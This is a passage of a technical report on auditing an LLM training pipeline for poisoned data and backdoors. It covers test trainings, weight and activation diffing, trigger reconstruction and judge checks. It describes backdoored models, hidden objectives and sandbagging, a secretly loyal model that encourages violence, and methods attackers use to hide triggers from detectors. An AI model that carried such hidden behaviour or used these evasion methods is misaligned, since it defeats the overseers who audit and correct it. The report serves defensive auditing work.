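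In six tests on small models, these estimates matched actual retraining results better than a simple sum. But the method assumes a modest change within one round of training, and a compound attack may jump from 3% to 80% across two rounds. The estimates could help an auditor decide which pairs to leave out first, but a low estimate isn't enough to clear a supplier.

### Measuring a change without the trigger

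All these designs compare attack success rates, which an auditor cannot measure without knowing the trigger. The best place to start is the list of suspicious phrases from the data inspection. The auditor can add each phrase to a few hundred harmful requests and ordinary tasks, then run the same prompts on every test model.

Average performance is a poor alternative. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) used a statistical estimate instead of retraining to predict how leaving out each of the 22 parts of a pretraining collection would change the model's loss. For most parts, the predicted change was very small. A supplier whose data has just as little effect on loss could still have planted a backdoor.

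The auditor should also save a checkpoint after every stage and compare each with the one before it. Comparing only the first and last models could miss an SFT backdoor that later training suppressed. Checkpoints from within a stage can help too. Sanderson and colleagues found that poison split between SFT and DPO reached a high success rate earlier in DPO training than poison in the DPO data alone, even though both ended above 90%.

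A behavioural comparison gives both checkpoints the same prompts and asks a language model to describe how the answers differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested this method and another that looks for differences in the answers' features. Both methods detected that one fine-tuned model gave harmful advice, but they missed that another had learned to assume its users were women, because the assumption rarely showed in answers to 1,000 ordinary prompts. A backdoor with a rare trigger would be even harder to detect.

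Comparing two models' token probabilities can reveal changes that their answers do not show. In *Diff Mining* (2026), Kocher, West and colleagues run a model before and after fine-tuning on ordinary text and, at each position, list the tokens whose scores rose most. They count which tokens appear most often in these lists. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a slightly higher score even in unrelated text. On models with planted biases, one pass found words related to about a third of the biases. The signal remained when the fine-tuning set contained twice as much unrelated text as relevant text.

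Other methods compare activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. Fine-tuning changes both the model and the kind of text it handles best, so it is hard to attribute a new internal feature to training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a small factorial design that solves this problem. Researchers run both the old and new models on both the old and new data and look for features in each combination. A feature found only in the new model on the new data probably came from fine-tuning.

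A third approach examines the weights and needs no text. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the old weights from the new ones to find the directions in which the model changed most. They then monitor for prompts that produce unusual activity along those directions. Across nine kinds of backdoored model, including some poisoned during PPO, the method flagged 93–100% of uses of the trigger and fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts. But it detects a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger, so it cannot show in advance that a model is clean.

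In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared the approaches on the same models. They planted five kinds of backdoor in a model with 4 billion weights and converted each method's findings into a ranked list of words. For a backdoor that made the model talk about whales, a good list would rank "whale" near the top. The best method, which used weights, put a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

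They also tried to hide the backdoors.

| What the method compares | If training removes traces of the backdoor from ordinary text | If the attacker reorders a layer's internal units, or trains only the layers that read the model's internal state |
|---|---|---|
| output probabilities | easily fails | still works |
| activations | easily fails | still works |
| weights | mostly unaffected | fails |

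An auditor should therefore use a weight comparison together with at least one of the others. The 11 out of 12 figure is also generous, because the researchers knew which word to look for, while an auditor would have to recognise it among many harmless ones.

Petrowitsch and colleagues show why a control is also necessary. One of their methods searches for the trigger instead of the behaviour. It often ranked the trigger first or second, but it ranked the trigger just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The method can therefore find a phrase the model learned to recognise even when there is no backdoor, so the auditor has to try the phrase and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

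In a test training, the run with the trusted substitute serves as the control. The auditor measures what changed during a stage in each run and looks for changes that occur only when the suspect supplier's data is present. This method can't detect a backdoor that was already in the base model, because the backdoor would be in the checkpoints from both before and after the stage.

### Choosing trusted substitutes

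The auditor should replace a supplier's data rather than remove it. Removing vendor A's 20,000 examples would leave only 5,000 in the SFT set, and that reduction alone would change the model. Removal can also implicate an innocent supplier, such as one who provided the clean number lists that Clarke and colleagues' backdoor needed.

The cheapest way to replace the SFT data is to keep the prompts and have another trusted model write new answers, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did for their controls. Independent annotators or a public reward model could relabel vendor C's pairs, but this would not correct a biased choice of pairs. Vendor D's prompts need replacing along with its code and graders, since poisoned prompts alone can create a backdoor during reinforcement learning.

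To leave out teacher model B, the auditor replaces its answers in both the SFT and the preference data. To leave out C, the auditor keeps B's answers but replaces C's labels and the answers C's writers produced. Otherwise, the auditor could not separate the effects of the two suppliers. The teacher that replaces B should also come from a different model family, to make subliminal learning less likely.

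A substitute that shares an ancestor with the original may contain the same poison, in which case leaving out the supplier changes nothing. The inventory should show most shared ancestors.

### Why a small trial can look clean

Smaller models take much less compute to train, and they are often useful for testing the effects of ordinary data. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changing the training data usually had similar effects on small and large models. Predictions tended to be poor only when the small model was about 370 times smaller than the large one.

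Backdoors appear to be less predictable. The Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights resisted the combined SFT and PPO attack that worked on models less than five times its size, and the pretraining backdoor studied by Hu and colleagues grew stronger with model size. An attack that works on a small trial model is a useful warning, but the larger model may still be vulnerable even if the attack fails on the small one.

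Using a smaller sample of the data is risky too. Suppose vendor A's delivery contains 90 poisoned examples, enough for some of the backdoors described earlier. A random tenth of the delivery would contain about nine, and the trial model might not learn the backdoor from so few. Test trainings should therefore use the full datasets, the real model size and the company's own training method.

### Separating an effect from chance

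Two training runs on identical data can produce backdoors of very different strength. Hu and colleagues trained each poisoned model with three seeds. The success rates here again allow 32 attempts per prompt.

| Model and checkpoint, file-path trigger | Lowest of three runs | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights, finished | 0.5% | 13.1% | 30.6% |
| 1.7 billion weights, finished | 24.4% | 51.9% | 83.5% |
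| 4 billion weights, after pretraining | 1.3% | 30.2% | 85.0% |
| 4 billion weights, finished | 87.9% | 92.7% | 96.7% |

An auditor who trained the smallest model once might have got the 0.5% run and concluded the data was safe. The last two rows show that the same poison can be obvious in one base model and almost invisible in another, though both become dangerous agents.

The variation matters most when the auditor wants to rank suppliers. The three runs with 1.7 billion weights have a standard deviation of about 30 points. If the auditor averages three runs with a supplier and three without, and both groups vary this much, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 24 points. Halving that error takes four times as many runs. The auditor can more easily tell whether an attack works at all, because Hu and colleagues' clean models never produced the command, so a single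 run that produces it is strong evidence.

Repeating the set of runs can also reveal effects that would be missed with a single set. Sengupta first estimated the random variation from one set of 16 runs, and the estimate was about six times too high because it included real effects. The second set showed that several smaller effects were also real.

Exactly reproducible training removes variation caused by the hardware. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes using it to trace sudden jumps in the loss to particular batches of data. Test trainings still need several seeds, because a backdoor that fails with one seed may succeed with another.

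### Starting from saved checkpoints

An auditor can save far more time by rerunning only the later stages than by shrinking the model, as Hu and colleagues' training times for their 4-billion-weight model show.

| Stage | Time and equipment | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.5 days on 16 graphics processors | 1,728 |
| SFT | 7.7 hours on 8 | 62 |
| DPO | 25 minutes on 8 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 9 hours on 4 | 36 |

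All of post-training took about 101 GPU-hours, or 6% of what pretraining took. Comparing pretraining datasets takes much more compute. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) trained four 1.5-billion-parameter models on a total of 184 billion tokens to compare four data mixtures.

Test runs can also share their early stages. Replacing vendor D affects only reinforcement learning, so that run can start from the existing preference-trained checkpoint. Replacing vendor C means going back to the SFT checkpoint. All 32 versions of the example pipeline would need only eight SFT runs, 16 preference runs and 32 reinforcement-learning runs. By Hu and colleagues' compute figures, that is about 1,700 GPU-hours instead of 3,230.

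Sharing one SFT checkpoint across runs has two drawbacks. If the SFT run produces an unusually weak backdoor, every model trained from it will look safer than it should. And if someone tampered with the saved checkpoint, all the runs will inherit the change. The auditor should compare the checkpoint's hash with the training record before using it, and repeat important results starting from a new SFT run.

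### An affordable plan for the example pipeline

The company can test its four post-training suppliers thoroughly and treat the base model separately. Changing the base model alters every weight, so the auditor can only compare how the finished models behave. This plan again uses the costs of the 4-billion-weight model and assumes the company saved its own checkpoints.

| Step | New training | GPU-hours |
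|---|---|---|
| 1. Train all eight combinations of A, B and C as far as the end of preference training | 3 SFT and 7 preference runs | 208 |
| 2. Continue selected models through reinforcement learning | 6 reinforcement-learning runs | 216 |
| 3. Repeat the real pipeline and the all-substitute version with a new seed | 2 complete post-training runs | 202 |
| 4. Use a different base model with all the real post-training data | 1 complete post-training run | 101 |
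| Total | | 727 |

The first step can reveal an attack that needs two of these suppliers, as well as an attack for which either supplier is enough. It costs less than running the four leave-one-out tests to the end because it postpones reinforcement learning, the most expensive part after SFT.

The six models in the second step are the four leave-one-out versions, a version with only vendor D's real environments, and one with substitutes for all four suppliers. Comparing them shows whether D creates a problem alone or completes one that another supplier started. They do not cover every combination of suppliers that includes D, so the company should add runs if D's prompts share a suspicious phrase with another supplier's data.

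If a behaviour disappears with the new base model in the fourth step, it must have depended on the old one. The old model may contain a planted backdoor, or the two base models may just learn differently. The company would need to repeat the test with a third base model before accusing the developer.

At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the plan costs about $2,200 in computing, plus the cost of making the substitutes and examining the models. A model with ten times as many weights would take roughly ten times the computing. If that is too expensive, the company should keep only the first step and the leave-one-out runs for C and D, which are cheap because they start from late checkpoints.

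The company should reserve part of the budget for repeating runs that look unusual. When vendor C sends a new delivery, the company can train on it from the saved SFT checkpoint, which takes about 39 GPU-hours, and compare the result with the model trained on the previous delivery.

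## Examining the finished model and tracing a finding to its source

Before running test trainings, an auditor has to decide which behaviour to measure. Test trainings also don't help if someone edited the finished weights, because there is no dataset to replace. In both cases the auditor needs to examine the model itself.

In a black-box audit, the auditor sends prompts and reads the answers. In a white-box audit, the auditor also reads the weights and activations. The company in the example pipeline has the weights of its own assistant and the base model, so it can run both kinds of audit on them, but it can run only a black-box audit on teacher model B.

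| Method | Access needed | What it can produce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning, by people or automated agents | the model's answers | an example of the behaviour | somebody has to create the right situation |
| Activation comparison | the weights and a clean comparison model | prompts that the model processes unusually | the test prompts must come close to the trigger |
| Weight comparison | weights from before and after training | a word from the trigger | an attacker who controls training can hide it |
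| Trigger reconstruction | the weights | a ranked list of possible triggers | may depend on the model having memorised the poison |

### Questioning the model

A black-box audit should use the exact model and system prompt that customers will get, with an untampered model for comparison. The auditor asks ordinary questions on many subjects and also asks directly about hidden aims. Three techniques can draw out answers that the model would not normally give:

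- prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the answer and the model continues;
- user-turn generation, in which the model writes what a user might say next;
- text completion, in which the model continues plain text without the format of a conversation.

If an answer looks odd, the auditor repeats the prompt, changing one detail at a time, to find out what the behaviour depends on.

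In a 2025 auditing game, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective related to reward hacking, which means earning high scores without doing what the graders intended, and trained the model to conceal it. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Asking the model directly never revealed the objective under realistic conditions. In another 2025 game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

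People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so researchers have built automated investigators. Anthropic's agent, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. It solved the same game only 13% of the time under realistic conditions, partly because it stuck to its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

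AuditBench is a broader test. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each version of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They used two methods to install each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which produced 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each tool. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

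| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with another model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User-turn generation, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three prompting techniques added nothing when the agent had to write all the prompts itself. The agent never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The honesty tool did harm because model outputs often described faults the models didn't have, and the agent followed those false leads.

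How the model had learned its behaviour mattered as much as the tool. Text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time on one group of models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour. On the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A data vendor's SFT examples are also conversations, so the second group is more relevant to vendor A.

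### Reading activations and weights

The simplest white-box method is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that recognised when backdoored models were about to misbehave. Their reported score was above 99% on a scale where guessing gives 50%, though the researchers built them without using the trigger. Such a probe recognises a backdoor only when it is active. It can warn a company that monitors its model in use, but it can't certify the model beforehand, because it will miss a backdoor that no test prompt triggers.

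Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to get closer to an unknown trigger. Their method has three steps:

- Take a public model that is assumed to be clean, possibly from a different family.
- Train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
- Run both models on a larger set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

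The clean model is trained to imitate how the suspect model processes ordinary prompts, but its training never includes the trigger, so the two models should differ most on prompts near the trigger. For a backdoor that responded to obsessive Harry Potter fans, the difference was about 204 standard deviations larger on trigger prompts than on ordinary ones, but only 3.7 larger on near misses. The near-miss result matters more in practice, because an auditor who already had the trigger prompts would not need the method.

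Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts for each model. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups come first, the top ten scored between about 0.3 and 0.8 for eight backdoors, compared with about 0.02 or less for a random order. However, the researchers had specified a few groups related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts. That assumption is less certain for a trigger nobody has thought of.

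A feature can also respond to a trigger without causing the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch.

An auditor can compare weights without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and measures how strongly the change acts on each token in the vocabulary. Training amplifies some tokens in every version of a model, so the method compares each token's score with its scores in at least five clean fine-tuned models. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested across two small models.

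Khilar also defeated the method by adding its score as a penalty during training. This hid the trigger in all eight models tested, and the backdoors still worked every time. The attack requires control of the training process, which the base-model developer has and vendor A does not. The method is therefore most promising against suppliers who can change only the data. The experiments used a synthetic task and models well below a billion weights, so they don't yet justify relying on the method for a commercial assistant.

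### Reconstructing the trigger

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner for open-weight models in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*. The scanner does not rely on assumptions about the trigger or the behaviour it causes. According to The Hacker News (2026), it extracts memorised text from the model and picks out suspicious strings. It then scores each string for signs of a backdoor, including unusual patterns in the model's outputs and attention, and returns a ranked list of possible triggers.

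*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. On six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most. The scanner also depends on memorisation, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation in one of their own backdoored models. The example company could run the scanner on its base model but not on teacher model B, because the scanner doesn't work on proprietary models.

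Other methods search for a string that produces bad behaviour. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers, three methods that gradually adjust a string never found the real trigger. They found general-purpose strings that got around the model's safety training. An auditor who finds such a string should therefore try it on a clean model before calling it a backdoor trigger. Ranking a list of candidate strings by attack success recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, so the list of suspicious phrases from the data inspection is valuable if it includes the trigger.

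Some poisoned models have no trigger to find. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that poisoning can make a model write insecure code in response to ordinary requests. The auditor then has to test for the security flaw itself.

### An audit with five levels of knowledge

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how much an auditor needs to know beforehand. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour a particular politician. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user, even towards violence. The models were meant to behave normally otherwise.

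The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it, at all three model sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme views and in at most 1% of those about other politicians. The training data included examples of refusing in these similar situations. A 7-billion-weight model trained without such examples also favoured other politicians in about 19% of conversations, which would give an auditor more chances to notice.

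The researchers audited each model with direct questions, two kinds of prefilling, text completion, and user-turn generation. They collected 30 responses per technique, or 150 at each level of knowledge. People checked every response that an automated judge flagged.

| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
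| 2 | they can also be secretly loyal to someone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | level 2, plus what activates the loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | level 2, plus the politician's name | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | everything | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

The politician's name was more useful than the activating condition. The most successful single technique at level 4 was asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly, which worked in 5 of 30 attempts.

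Petri, which holds whole conversations with the model, could not reliably tell tampered models from untampered ones at the first four levels. At level 5, people who read its 20 conversations with each model saw the loyal behaviour in 40% for the smallest model, 50% for the middle one and 40% for the largest. But the untampered model with 1.5 billion weights also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, more than its tampered counterpart, so an auditor who had not compared the two might have mistaken the untampered model for a tampered one.

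Changing the politician's name was a better check. When the auditor knew everything, the five techniques revealed loyalty to the real politician in 18% of attempts on the 7-billion-weight model. With four other politicians' names, the same techniques appeared to reveal loyalty in 4–8% of attempts.

### Why the training data revealed more

Lamerton and Roger also mixed the poisoned data with ordinary conversations and trained three more 7-billion-parameter models. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated 100 random conversations from each mixture on a scale of 1 to 5 for how concerning they were as training data. Its instructions did not mention politicians or loyalty.

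| Poison fraction | Success when activated | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, actually poisoned | Poisoned conversations expected among the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) | about 12 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 5 | 3 (60%) | about 6 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 3 | 1 (33%) | about 3 |

Questioning the same three models revealed nothing at the first three levels and at most one response in 150 at level 4. The monitor did better because each poisoned conversation contained the politician, the user's extreme views and the harmful encouragement together, so it only had to detect that something was wrong. Someone questioning the model had to create the right combination first. Testing 100 possible politicians with 50 possible conditions, at 20 conversations per pair, would take 100,000 conversations.

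The counts are so small that one poisoned conversation out of three flagged is compatible with a true precision anywhere from about 6% to 79%. The monitor flagged two clean conversations in every sample, so its precision probably fell because there were fewer poisoned conversations to find.

The poison was also plentiful and easy to recognise. The researchers lowered the poisoned fraction by adding clean data, so each model still saw poisoned conversations about 48,000 times. In the same setup, a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger reached 100% success within about 900 training examples. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that more sophisticated poison could evade a data monitor entirely.

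The results from these models support only the fairly narrow conclusion that common black-box techniques can miss a behaviour that depends on several conditions. Similar results at three sizes suggest that this isn't limited to the smallest models, but even 32 billion weights is small for a commercial assistant. Two of the three diluted models never showed the behaviour in Petri's conversations, even when Petri had all the details, so some of the audit's failures reflect weak backdoors as well as weak auditing. A better-resourced attacker could make the behaviour more reliable.

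White-box auditing might be easier on such models than on real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations, whereas behaviour that develops over long training may be more diffuse. Lamerton and Roger did not test white-box methods.

### What a clean result is worth

In the earlier example, a clean result from an audit that catches 60% of backdoors lowers the chance of one from 5% to about 2%. If the trigger is so unusual that the same audit has only a 5% chance of catching the backdoor, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 4.9%, so the auditor learns almost nothing.

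Adding more prompts of the same kind improves an audit only slowly. If one ordinary prompt in a million contains the trigger, an audit with 100,000 such prompts has about a 90% chance of never including the trigger. A report of a clean result should therefore state which situations the auditor tried, what the auditor knew beforehand, and how many planted backdoors of various kinds the same procedure found.

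White-box audits also have theoretical limits. Khilar cites proofs that an attacker who builds certain kinds of neural network can plant a backdoor that no efficient examination of the weights could detect. The proofs do not cover the large language models discussed here, and they assume that the attacker sets the weights directly. Another result Khilar cites suggests that backdoors installed through poisoned data may be easier to reconstruct. An auditor should therefore trust a clean white-box result less when the suspect is the base-model developer than when it is vendor A.

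### Checking the audit's own graders

Most of these audits use a language model to judge the answers, and its mistakes can change the result. In Lamerton and Roger's static audits, only 71 of the 106 responses the judge flagged were real detections. In a separate check of 50 conversations, the judge agreed with people 90% of the time, and all five errors were false alarms.

The judge also refused to score some material. Of 34,447 requests, 271 failed even after retries, and 83% of those failures came from conversations meant to activate the loyalty. The harmful material that the audit was looking for triggered the judge's content filter. This had little effect on the results, but counting missing scores as clean would bias an audit in the model's favour.

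These errors were unintentional, but a safety classifier is also a trained model, so an attacker could give it a backdoor that makes it approve harmful answers.

The example company should not use teacher model B as a judge, because B might approve habits it passed on to the assistant. The judge should come from a developer that supplied nothing to the pipeline. It would also help to add a second judge from another independent developer and to include known bad answers to see whether the judges catch them. People should read a random sample of the answers that both judges passed as well as those they flagged.

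### Tracing a finding in the example pipeline

Suppose the company's auditor notices that the finished assistant recommends one firm's accounting software when a question mentions a merger. The numbers in this example are invented.

The auditor first reproduces the behaviour. The firm appears in 136 of 200 answers to questions that mention a merger, and in 6 of 200 answers to similar questions that don't. The auditor repeats the test without the system prompt, in case someone put an instruction to recommend the firm there, and confirms that the model's hash matches the released version. Other models rarely recommend the firm when given the same questions.

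The next step is to run the same questions on every saved checkpoint. The base model needs a few example questions and answers first.

| Checkpoint | Questions mentioning a merger | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 1% |
| After SFT | 9% | 2% |
| After preference training | 71% | 3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 68% | 3% |

The large jump points to the preference data, but the behaviour had already started to appear after SFT. With 200 questions, a difference between 9% and 2% is unlikely to be due to chance. An auditor who looked only for the biggest jump would investigate vendor C and overlook the SFT data.

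Provenance records then narrow the search. The auditor looks for answers that mention both mergers and the firm, and finds 40 SFT examples and 300 preference pairs. Teacher model B wrote all 40 SFT answers and the better answer in 290 of the pairs. Vendor C handled the pairs but never had access to the SFT answers, so a dishonest employee at C would not explain both sets.

Finally, the company retrains the model with the suspect answers and again with replacements written by another trusted model. This table gives the average of three runs after preference training.

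| Data used | Recommends the firm when a question mentions a merger |
|---|---|
| all the original data | 70% |
| B's suspect answers replaced in both datasets | 3% |
| replaced only in the SFT data | 41% |
| replaced only in the preference data | 10% |
| the same number of B's other answers replaced | 69% |

The last row is a control, which shows that replacing arbitrary answers in B has no effect. The suspect answers in the two datasets also reinforce each other, with an interaction of 70 − 10 − 41 + 3 = 22 points. Based on the earlier compute figures for training a 4-billion-weight model, these runs would take about 790 GPU-hours.

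The company now knows which answers caused the behaviour, but not why B wrote them. B's provider may have sold the firm favourable treatment, an attacker may have poisoned B, or B may have picked up the preference from advertising in its training data. If the same version of B is still available, the company can ask it the original questions again. If B does not recommend the firm this time, somebody may have altered the answers after B wrote them, although random variation between answers could also explain a small difference.

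### When further training hides a behaviour

The company might prefer to keep the model and train it on a few thousand good answers. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows why a good test result afterwards may be misleading. The paper studies emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models that gave harmful answers on many subjects after training on insecure code.

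In one experiment, they mixed the insecure code with harmless conversations. In another, they trained on the code first, then on the conversations. They asked the models ordinary questions, then repeated the questions with a system prompt asking for answers in a code-like format. The table gives the rates of harmful answers for GPT-4o.

| Training data | Ordinary questions | Code-like format |
|---|---|---|
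| 20% insecure code, mixed with harmless conversations | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, mixed with harmless conversations | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | close to 0% | 0.41% |

Mixing the bad examples with good ones hid the behaviour almost completely from ordinary questions, but the behaviour remained common in the code-like format. This matters for audits because a vendor's bad examples normally reach the model mixed in this way. Later training on harmless conversations removed the behaviour much more effectively. A little remained in the code-like format, at about ten times the rate for ordinary questions, so this experiment is only modest evidence that later training hides behaviour.

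Dubiński and colleagues cite stronger evidence from an Anthropic study of reward hacking in a more realistic training process. Safety training on chat conversations removed the misbehaviour from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent. The earlier *Sleeper Agents* study also found that training against a backdoor could teach a model to hide it.

Dubiński and colleagues think a model can lower its training loss on bad examples either by changing how it behaves everywhere or by learning to behave badly only in situations like those in the examples. Harmless conversations contradict the general change but rarely include those situations, so they do little to correct the conditional one.

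A third remedy, inoculation prompting, has the same weakness. Developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, so that the model won't repeat it without the instruction. In one experiment this mostly suppressed an unwanted persona, but the persona returned almost every time the instruction was present. Instructions with the opposite meaning sometimes brought it back too. The effect was weaker when models learned from their own answers or from examples that included reasoning. All these experiments used small-scale SFT, so they don't show how often this happens after full reinforcement learning.

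### Repairing the model or retraining it

If the company knows which data caused the behaviour and has a checkpoint from before the model was trained on that data, it should normally retrain from that checkpoint. For the 4-billion-weight model, retraining takes from 36 GPU-hours if the behaviour entered during reinforcement learning to 101 if it entered during SFT. If the behaviour came from the base model, the company also has to choose and check a new one.

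In the merger example, the company has to go back to the base model, because the SFT checkpoint already contains a weak form of the behaviour. Retraining takes about an eighth as much computing as the investigation did. The choice would be harder if the model were large and the source still unknown.

The company also has to discard anything the tampered model helped make, such as training answers, scores or filtered datasets. Otherwise the new model could inherit the behaviour from them.

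Repair makes more sense when the company can't retrain the affected stage, as with the base model, or needs to reduce harm while a replacement is in training. Some specialised methods look better than ordinary fine-tuning. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a method that trains a model to behave well while researchers disturb its activations, which improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. Editing the weights that reveal a trigger is less promising. When Khilar restored all the weights that the detection method uses to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

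A repaired model needs harder tests than a retrained one. For the merger example, the auditor should ask about takeovers and office moves as well as mergers, using the format and style of the suspect examples. The auditor should also test the assistant as an agent if customers use it that way, and compare all the results with those of a model never trained on the suspect data. If the repaired model still recommends the firm more often than that model does, the company should use it only until the retrained version is ready.
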